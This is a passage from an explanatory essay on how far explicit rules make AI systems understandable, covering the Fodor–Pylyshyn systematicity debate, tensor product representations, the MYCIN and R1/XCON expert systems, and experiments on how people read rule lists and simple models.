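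The criterion determines how much someone can learn by reading a system's stored instructions. When the lender's program executes "if the applicant has a steady income and no past default, approve", one step of the computation is also a statement about the applicant. A reader who traces the steps can therefore find a reason for the decision, but only if they know what the symbols stand for, which the person in the Chinese room does not. A reader can trace the sums for A and B just as accurately, but no step corresponds to either of the lender's rules. To explain the decision in the lender's terms, the reader has to work out what the steps mean in combination.

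However, the rules of a symbolic system may not be readable. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a symbolic machine must store the expressions it works on, but its rules can be built into the machinery. For example, a program that analyses sentences must store the structure of each sentence, but the grammar it applies may not appear anywhere in its memory. Some procedures must be built in, because a stored rule does nothing until something applies it, and if that always required another stored rule, no rule could ever be applied. Anyone studying a machine with built-in rules would have to infer them from the way the expressions change, although the expressions themselves would have meanings.

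Chalmers's criterion also depends on interpretation, because anything people interpret as a representation counts as one. A network that looks subsymbolic when researchers examine its individual units might turn out to compute on concepts once they find the right directions in its activations. The stricter condition would then no longer hold, even though the network's weights had not changed.

### Systematicity and the dilemma

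Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought has a kind of structure that networks, as connectionists then conceived them, could not explain. They compared two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The symbolic machine has the expression "A&B" on a tape and copies whatever comes before the "&". The expression contains "A" as a part, and the same procedure works for any pair of statements, however complicated. In the network, a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way without it. Spreading each item over many units doesn't change this by itself, because the parts of a pattern need not mean anything.

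One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments concerns productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences. They argued that a finite mind could have this capacity only if it built its thoughts from reusable parts. They also argued that adding memory to a computer doesn't change its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that human abilities are unlimited even in principle, since people cannot follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow a chain of clauses such as "the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house", and that the other sentence is hard because memory is limited. But they preferred to rely on a premise that connectionists would find harder to reject.

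Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise was systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A tourist who has memorised part of a phrase book could easily know one sentence without the other. The difference makes sense if native speakers build both sentences from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thoughts are systematic too, including those of animals. They were prepared to bet that a creature able to pick out the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out the reverse. Inference seemed to follow the same pattern, since nobody concludes P from "P and Q and R" while being unable to conclude it from "P and Q". Neural networks in general can have such gaps, and whether a given network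 does depends on its wiring and training.

*Systematicity redux* presents the resulting challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, they do not have an adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as accounts of how brains implement symbols, but thought such accounts might constrain psychology no more than biophysics does. Finding that a trained network implements symbols would be welcome to someone trying to understand it, because they could work out the symbols and mostly ignore the weights.

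Part of the disagreement was about how stable meanings are. Smolensky thought that the pattern for "coffee" would differ between "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", and that the variants would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings were merely similar, they argued, someone would have to explain why the conclusion is guaranteed. Smolensky's view allows for systems that usually reason validly but sometimes make mistakes, so whether he has to provide a guarantee depends on how reliably people reason.

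The argument shows that a network need not be systematic, but it doesn't show that trained networks aren't. Chalmers cited experiments from around 1990 in which networks seemed to be as systematic as symbolic models. Smolensky replied mathematically, by showing how a vector could represent a structure of symbols.

### Tensor product representations

The difficulty is easiest to see when a network represents a sentence by adding up vectors for its words. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (2, 0) and "dogs" is (3, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" is

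(1, 2) + (2, 0) + (3, 1) = (6, 3)

"Dogs chase cats" also adds up to (6, 3), because the order of addition makes no difference. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026) notes that the same problem arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols. One remedy is to use separate, unrelated vectors for cats as subject and cats as object. But then the encoding doesn't explain why a system that has one of these vectors should have the other, which is the gap Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized.

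Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, assigns one vector to each word, called a filler, and another to each position, called a role. It binds a filler to its role with an outer product, a table in which every entry of one vector is multiplied by every entry of the other. In McCoy's (2025) example from *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, the outer product of (9, 5) and (10, 100, 1000) has the rows 90, 900, 9000 and 50, 500, 5000. To represent a sentence, the method adds the tables for all its words.

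Let the subject role be (1, 1, 0), the verb role (0, 1, 1) and the object role (1, 0, 1). Each binding is a table with two rows:

| Binding or sentence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| chase as verb | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| dogs as object | 3, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **cats chase dogs** (sum of the above) | 4, 3, 5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| **dogs chase cats** | 4, 5, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |

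The two sentences now have different codes. Written out in a line, "cats chase dogs" is the vector (4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1). This is a distributed representation, since no entry stands for a word. The first entry is 1 from "cats" plus 3 from "dogs", and it is also 4 in the other sentence.

A procedure called unbinding recovers the word in a given role. For the subject, it uses the vector (½, ½, −½), which gives 1 when measured against the subject role and 0 against the other two. Applying it to each row of "cats chase dogs" gives

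top row: (4 + 3 − 5) / 2 = 1

bottom row: (3 + 2 − 1) / 2 = 2

The result, (1, 2), is the vector for "cats". The same calculation on "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. McCoy and colleagues add that it can still be highly accurate when they are not. However, the vectors can become large, because the number of entries is the length of a filler multiplied by the length of a role. Fillers of 1,000 entries and roles of 10 need a vector of 10,000.

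This code is a counterexample to the claim that distributed patterns cannot have meaningful structure. Any system that forms codes in this way and can represent "cats chase dogs" has what it needs to represent "dogs chase cats". Simple operations can also act on the structure. With the roles chosen here, exchanging the second and third columns of the table turns either sentence into the other. The same exchange swaps subject and object for any words, much as the symbolic machine's procedure works for any pair of statements.

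Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's solution in 1990. A symbolic machine cannot write "cats chase dogs" without writing "cats", but a network can hold the six numbers above without the vector (1, 2) being present anywhere in it. They argued that something absent cannot cause anything, so the parts of a tensor product cannot explain the network's behavior in the way that the parts of an expression explain a symbolic machine's. They also held that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when he needed to explain why minds have to be.

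The column exchange weakens Fodor and McLaughlin's point about causes. Its result depends on which word is the subject and which is the object, yet the operation never extracts either word. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the six numbers caused the result, but by much the same reasoning, only the voltages in a computer's memory would cause anything, not its symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that the parts of an expression may be scattered across a computer's memory, so physical adjacency cannot be what matters.

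Their other point is harder to answer, because the tensor product is designed by hand and training might not produce it. McCoy and colleagues have since tested whether language models learn it. The same point also applies to some extent to symbolic machines, since a programmer could write a grammar that accepts "John" only as a subject. To explain why minds must be systematic, a symbolic theorist has to add that the mind's grammar has no such restrictions.

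### What each position predicts about a network

How well rules can explain a trained network depends on which position is right. If the network implements a symbol system, some set of rules describes it exactly. Those rules would match every output, and their intermediate steps would correspond to states inside the network. Any remaining mismatch would be the researcher's mistake, and more work should remove it. A pure tensor product network with independent roles would be of this kind, even though none of its units means anything alone.

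If Smolensky is right, the rules will fit some of the network's behaviour closely and some of it only roughly. Adding exceptions will improve the fit, but the researcher can remove the last errors only by describing the network's units instead of concepts. The past-tense network, as Rumelhart and McClelland described it, fits this prediction, since "add -ed" describes much of its behaviour and the weights account for the rest.

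Eliminative connectionists went further and held that symbols and rules have no place in the explanation. On their view, a set of rules might match a network's output on the cases tested, but it would correspond to nothing inside the network and could fail without warning on new cases. A full explanation would consist of the weights, the activations and the training that produced them.

Matching a network's outputs exactly is too easy a test to decide between these positions, because any network with a finite number of possible inputs can be matched by a list with one rule per input, such as the eight rows of the loan table. The symbolic prediction is interesting only if the rules are far shorter than such a list and use concepts that people have. To show that the rules also describe how the network works, researchers need to find the network states that correspond to the steps in the rules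 and check that altering those states changes the output as the rules imply.

Philosophical argument cannot establish which prediction holds for a particular trained network. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned from what a network's architecture guarantees, but training can produce structure that the architecture does not guarantee. The same kind of network can implement a symbol system, approximate one, or do neither, and this may vary by task. McCoy and colleagues observe that neural networks are now the strongest AI systems in language, mathematics and programming, areas where symbolic theory has traditionally been strongest. This success does not settle the matter either, because each side can explain it.

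A short, exact set of rules whose steps matched a network's internal states would refute the subsymbolic hypothesis for that network. But failing to find such rules would be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because the researcher might have looked for the wrong concepts.

Connectionists also had practical reasons for giving up on rules, based on attempts to build and use symbolic programs. Smolensky reported that many of them found these programs too brittle to model real expertise, and thought it impractical to write expert knowledge or common sense as rules.

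## What experience with rule-based systems shows

People have tested explicit rules longest in expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply it to new cases. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation began using R1 in 1980 to work out how the parts in a customer's order should fit together. The people who built and maintained these two systems wrote detailed accounts of what they could and could not learn from the rules.

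### Asking MYCIN why

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN accounted for its conclusions. One of its rules covers organisms that are round and gram-negative, meaning that they do not hold a standard laboratory dye. It concludes that such an organism is probably *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis. In LISP, the conclusion looks like this:

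(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)

The 800 represents a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Every rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions. Each function had a template that MYCIN used to translate rules into English automatically, so doctors read the same rules that the program executed.

MYCIN worked by backward chaining. It began with a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, and looked up the rules whose conclusions could answer it. It then treated the conditions of those rules as new questions and looked up rules for those too. When no rule could settle a condition, the program prompted the doctor for the information.

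In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was a gram-negative rod able to grow with or without oxygen. It listed these findings and printed Rule 037, under which such an organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch it in hospital. A second WHY brought up the next rule, which used the category to identify the organism. The HOW command showed where a finding had come from. MYCIN cited Rule 027 for the organism's need for oxygen, and for the dye test it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

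These answers were accurate because they came from a record of the steps MYCIN had taken. But a doctor who asked WHY could learn only which rule needed a fact, and got no reason to believe the rule itself.

### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey ran into this limit when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Neither fact was in MYCIN, so the program could state the rule but not justify it.

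The missing reason matters when the rule gives bad advice. Clancey points out that tetracycline will not kill a young patient but the infection might, so a doctor who knows that the rule is meant to protect the teeth can decide to break it. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell how much harm breaking it would do. Another of his examples is a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley. Cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because unusual winds had carried the fungus there. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not account for them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe the same weakness in expert systems of this type generally, whose rules often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain.

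Clancey also found that the rules concealed a strategy for diagnosis. Rule 535, which he calls the alcoholic rule, has five conditions:

1. The patient needs treatment for meningitis.
2. The evidence is only circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for the bacteria *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them from top to bottom, and checking one could set off a long series of other rules and questions. The first and third conditions made it establish that the patient had meningitis before considering which kind, a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis. The fourth prevented it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Only the fifth, alcoholism, is the medical evidence that the rule is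 about. Alcoholism matters because it lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences, but the rule leaves this out too.

The rule does not distinguish these purposes. A reader who took all five conditions as medical evidence might conclude that being over 17 makes this kind of meningitis more likely. Moving the fourth condition to the end would leave the logic intact but make the program ask about alcohol use even when the patient is a toddler.

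The order of the rules themselves, by contrast, had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them by number, which depended on when someone had entered them. It therefore tried the alcoholism rule (Rule 535) before the steroids rule (Rule 543), and a student watching could have mistaken this order for medical judgement. A reader could see both kinds of order but could not tell from the rules which one reflected a doctor's thinking.

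When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experts skip steps that stay the same from case to case. Clancey later supplied some of the reasons and wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a general account of how bacteria enter the body, spread and multiply. Reorganising the rules for a successor, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

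Anyone can confirm these omissions by reading Rule 535, so the finding does not depend on how many users Clancey observed. The omissions also don't show that MYCIN's advice was poor, and Clancey writes that the program solved problems well without the missing knowledge. In the 1970s his group thought the reason for a rule showed that the rule was correct, but he later became more cautious about what a reason could add. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, calls such reasons design rationales produced after the fact, which help later readers see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it.

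### How R1 grew

MYCIN's builders wanted to teach with their rules, while Digital's engineers had to keep changing theirs. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, and some combinations didn't work or lacked a necessary part. John McDermott built a prototype of R1 at Carnegie Mellon University in about three months, as he describes in *The Formative Years*. The table's figures up to 1980 are his. The later ones come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, who worked at Digital, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). By then the system was called XCON.

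| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | special cases added |
| June 1980 | about 500 | rewritten in a new version of the rule language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | new abilities and missing knowledge added |
| 1984 | 2,500 | handles all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules change every year |

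Changing half of 6,200 rules in a year means changing about 60 a week. Any kind of program would have needed much of this work, because Digital kept introducing new products.

R1's first years provide good evidence in favour of rules. Digital had tried several times to automate the task with ordinary software and failed. The rules R1 gained in the second half of 1980 included some for planning the layout of a computer room and some for meeting individual customers' requirements. R1 also became able to configure incomplete orders in two ways. McDermott had not planned for this or for customers' requirements, but he could add both with virtually no change to the existing rules.

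He also reported that adding knowledge piece by piece tended to make the program "convoluted" and harder for a human maintainer to understand. When his team rewrote it in 1980, they removed about 100 unneeded rules that tested whether a goal had been reached. They eliminated another 150 or so by merging duplicates, generalising and simplifying. All of these rules had been readable, but their author was surprised by how much smaller the new version was.

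People mostly found R1's mistakes by looking at its output. In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked its plans for 50 real orders. The first order took eight hours and most of the others took about an hour each. The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. During eight months of regular use in 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of these reports were due to incorrect or missing rules, and another fifth described problems that did not exist. Explicit rules helped McDermott correct a mistake once someone had noticed it, but his account contains little sign that anyone found mistakes by reading the rules.

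People also needed training to maintain these systems. McDermott estimated that a new maintainer needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. According to Polit, Digital's group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the system alone. The company later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Digital was rewriting it in a new language, RIME, designed to make maintenance easier. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* reports that the behavior of rules like XCON's is hard to predict partly because the order in which they fire depends on principles that the rules don't state.

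### Three rules and three policies

R1 ran in a cycle. On each turn, the rule language found every rule whose conditions held, chose one, carried out its action and started again. An action could make other rules apply or stop them from applying, so the choice could affect everything that followed. A small version of the lender's program shows how:

1. If the applicant has a past default, put a risk flag on the application.
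2. If the applicant has a guarantor, remove any risk flag.
3. If the applicant has a steady income and there is no risk flag, approve.

Suppose the program tries each rule once, in a fixed order, and refuses anyone it has not approved. The table shows what happens to two applicants who both have an income and a past default.

| Order | Without a guarantor | With a guarantor | Resulting policy for people with an income |
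|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | refuse | approve | a guarantor makes up for a past default |
| 2, 1, 3 | refuse | refuse | a past default always rules the applicant out |
| 3, 1, 2 | approve | approve | past defaults do not matter |

The same three sentences produce three different lending policies depending on their order, and no single sentence contains any of those policies. In the second order, the program removes a flag that isn't there yet and then adds it. In the third, it approves the loan before checking the applicant's history.

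Hallmark's *Conflict resolution* gives a case with only two rules, written to test programs against a web standard. One rule deletes a fact and the other draws a conclusion from it. Unless the rules have priorities, nothing guarantees that the program will reach the conclusion.

A reader can work out the result of a short list of rules by hand if their order is fixed. R1's language made this harder because the order depended on the data. McDermott explains that when two rules applied and one used all the other's data plus more, the language ran that one first, on the assumption that it was meant for a special case. OPS5, the version R1 used from 1980, also favoured rules that matched the newest data, according to UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*. A maintainer who narrowed a rule by adding a condition could therefore also move it ahead of other rules. McDermott says that the choice between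 rules often made no difference in R1, although R1 relied heavily on the preference for special cases. He also grouped the rules by subtask, which limited how many could apply at once.

### Names that readers trust

Clancey found that the meaning of "significant" in MYCIN's rules had grown over time to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory sample. The program still worked correctly because it used the term only as a label to connect rules, but someone reading a rule had to guess which meaning its author intended.

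In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built R1) had already complained about names in AI programs. He called the problem "wishful mnemonics", which Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains as the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the names suggest. Such names make a program appear to have abilities that its author only hoped to give it. Ireson-Paine notes that Drew McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

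In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned this complaint into an argument about interpretability. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts from a textbook diagram of causes. In the diagram, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand but, as with the lender's rules, the labels make no difference to the calculation. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

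Wentworth argues that interpretability means finding out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world. A researcher who finds a unit that responds reliably to trees has made progress on this. A variable named "tree" needs the same check, but the name may discourage people from making it. He suggests that when a network's parts are unlabelled, people can at least see that they don't know what those parts represent.

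Several people objected in the discussion that followed. One commenter thought that Wentworth had compared the wrong things. Someone can build an interpretable neural network by choosing the meaning of every unit in advance and setting the weights to match, as in the version of the loan network with one unit per rule. The probabilistic models that people find readable are also built by hand. On this view, learning makes a system opaque, so a probabilistic model with a billion learned, unnamed variables would be opaque too.

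Another commenter accepted the main point but called the title too strong. A probabilistic model that needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The commenter suggested a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

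A third objection concerned structure. Discovering that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic reasoning on a huge diagram of causes would be a great advance, even if researchers could not interpret the diagram, but anyone who builds a probabilistic model knows this about the model from the start. Someone who worked on such models added that people have written very large symbolic models that remain useful and comparatively easy to interpret, including the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator. The reply was that these examples may be weak evidence about a learned model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated than the small models researchers have produced so far.

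Wentworth's central claim still holds, because a label does not prove what a variable represents. But the objections do show that labels in a hand-built system are some evidence of what its variables represent. MYCIN's developers chose the terms and then wrote rules to fit them, and Clancey could ask them what they had meant. A neural network's variables are set by a training procedure, so there is no developer who can explain what each one was meant to represent.

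### Code written faster than people can review it

Program code consists of explicit instructions with names chosen to help readers, and AI now writes a lot of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, but the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

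These figures imply that people reviewed more code than before and still fell behind. For every 100 changes before the order, there were about 200 afterwards. People reviewed about 89 of the first 100 and about 136 of the 200, so the number they did not review rose nearly sixfold, from about 11 to 64. Changes written by AI also waited longer for review than comparable ones. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

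The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so this gives no sign that the code became much worse. But a team can keep working code that no member can explain, and the study measured whether someone reviewed a change, not whether they understood it. Doctors who worked with MYCIN could read every rule but did not have the reasons behind them, while this company's developers increasingly had code that no person had reviewed.

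### How far the cases can be generalised

The single case of MYCIN is enough to refute the claim that explicit rules always make a system understandable, because Clancey needed help from the people who wrote its rules to find out what their conditions were for. Cases can also reveal problems that nobody would have thought to test for, such as a condition that exists only to prevent a silly question.

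They are much weaker evidence of how common or how serious such problems are. XCON became harder to change while its rules, products and range of tasks were all growing, and no one maintained a system of the same size in another form for comparison. Some accounts also come from people who had reason to look for faults in the older designs. Clancey was developing a replacement, NEOMYCIN, and Soloway and colleagues were assessing whether another, RIME, would be easier to maintain. John McDermott's remarks about convoluted rules are more persuasive in this respect because he was describing his own successful program.

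None of these accounts reports a test of how well maintainers could predict the effects of a proposed change. Such a test would have to give people with similar training the same problem with different sets of rules, to separate the difficulty of the rules from the difficulty of the task.

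## Experiments on how well people understand explicit rules

Experimenters have run tests of this kind on much smaller models, mostly with participants recruited online. The results bear on Rudin's (2018) argument, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, developers should train a model that people can read instead of training an opaque one and explaining it afterwards.

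### Learning a readable model from the start

Rudin's main objection to explaining an opaque model is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agreed on every input, the simpler one could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and a reader may not know which cases those are. This objection has less force against research on a network's internal states, which tries to describe how the network works rather than imitate its outputs.

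An explanation can match a model's predictions almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Suppose the model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the American data. A second model, built to explain the first, could closely match its predictions by using race. A defendant who read this explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model had used their race.

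Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different learning methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Rudin's team gained more by reading the models, which helped them find and correct problems in the data.

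Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a short list of rules could predict reoffending. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. Angelino and colleagues divided them into ten groups and trained the program ten times, holding out a different group for testing each time. In seven of the ten runs, CORELS produced these rules or the same ones in another order:

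1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists' predictions were correct for 66.5% of the people held out for testing. Predictions from COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, were correct for 66.0%, counting a medium or high risk score as a prediction of reoffending. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin points out that if people enter 1% of these wrongly, more than half the forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

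Finding a short rule list can take far more computation than reading one. Angelino and colleagues estimated that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. Their algorithm, CORELS, took about 36 seconds because it rules out groups of lists that provably cannot beat the best one found so far.

These results are good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy, but they are weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. CORELS did about as well as eight other learning methods, but none of them was a neural network. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a major advantage in computer vision. A rule list needs inputs that already mean something, such as an age, and a single pixel means very little. No one has a short list of rules that can translate a novel or write a program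 either, so Rudin's proposal doesn't offer a replacement for a language model.

A reader can find odd predictions in the CORELS list. It predicts that a 21-year-old woman with three earlier offences will reoffend, but that a 19-year-old woman with the same record will not. The rules alone don't show whom the errors affect. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, although the CORELS list doesn't include race. Angelino and colleagues needed the data to suggest a reason. The Black people in the records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people.

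### Tables, trees and rules

Rudin's proposal also depends on people being able to use readable models well. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared four ways of presenting a model. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and their outcomes, like the eight-row table for the lender. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The other two formats were ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several quantities, much as the loan network checks whether A + B is greater than 1.5.

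Participants used these models to solve problems. They answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and voted tables the easiest to use. This advantage may not extend to large models, because a full table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no condition. The advantage may also depend on the task. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 study in which users preferred trees to tables for games.

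Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately when each rule stood alone than when each applied only if the earlier ones did not. This fits the experience with expert systems, where readers had to know which rule would run first. In the CORELS list, the order does not matter because the first three rules all lead to the same prediction.

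### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues then varied the rules themselves. They invented a computer system that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. One rule, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables when it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a program might learn.

In three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted them, and worked out whether changing one fact would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who passed a practice test and took no more than five minutes on any question. The table shows the estimated number of seconds that each change to the rules added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

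| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the new concepts separately, by name | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in several rules, slowed people down in both settings. More lines and longer recommendations had statistically significant effects in only one setting, and repetition had none in either. Removing repetition may therefore do little to make rules more readable.

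Lage and colleagues expected people to answer faster when a concept had its own name and definition, since this shortens the other rules. They answered more slowly, possibly because they had to find the definition before they could apply the rule. However, participants had no chance to get used to the names, so a programmer who sees the same name every day might still benefit from it.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers set no time limit and told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules mostly slowed people down. People did make more mistakes, and usually took longer, when they had to work out the effect of changing a fact than when they had to choose a recommendation. Someone repairing a program has to answer many questions of the harder kind, so a test of simple prediction may make rules look easier to maintain than they are.

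### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

In the experiments on aliens, the rules were always right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a formula rather than a set of rules, but simple enough to read. It added up amounts for an apartment's features, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

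The formula used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the amounts or only the final estimate. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded estimates for almost all of the apartments, so differences in participants' behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Although people who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model best, they were no more willing to follow it, and departed from its estimates about as much as people whose eight-feature formula was hidden. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted their model's estimates.

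The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the estimate, making it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with typical American prices gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the two groups then corrected its mistakes about equally well. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it the groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment. The results fit this explanation, although such a direct warning might have helped whatever the cause.

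Reading the formula did help the researchers find weaknesses in the model. They could see from the amounts in it that the model would overvalue apartments with too many bathrooms, so they chose such apartments, and they noted that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The participants, by contrast, were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments are therefore evidence that showing people a formula while they make decisions can backfire, but not that reading a model is a poor way to look for faults.

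### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

People may be able to apply a rule without finding it convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers pairs of rules that differed in length but covered a similar number of cases, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The longer one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

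The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments from 258 people. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities. The correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

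Some of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". A party for "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, but a rule with two conditions joined by "and" applies only when both hold. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with an entry quiz on this point. The preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. In the mushroom experiment, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44%, which suggests that many participants in the first experiment had not understood the rules.

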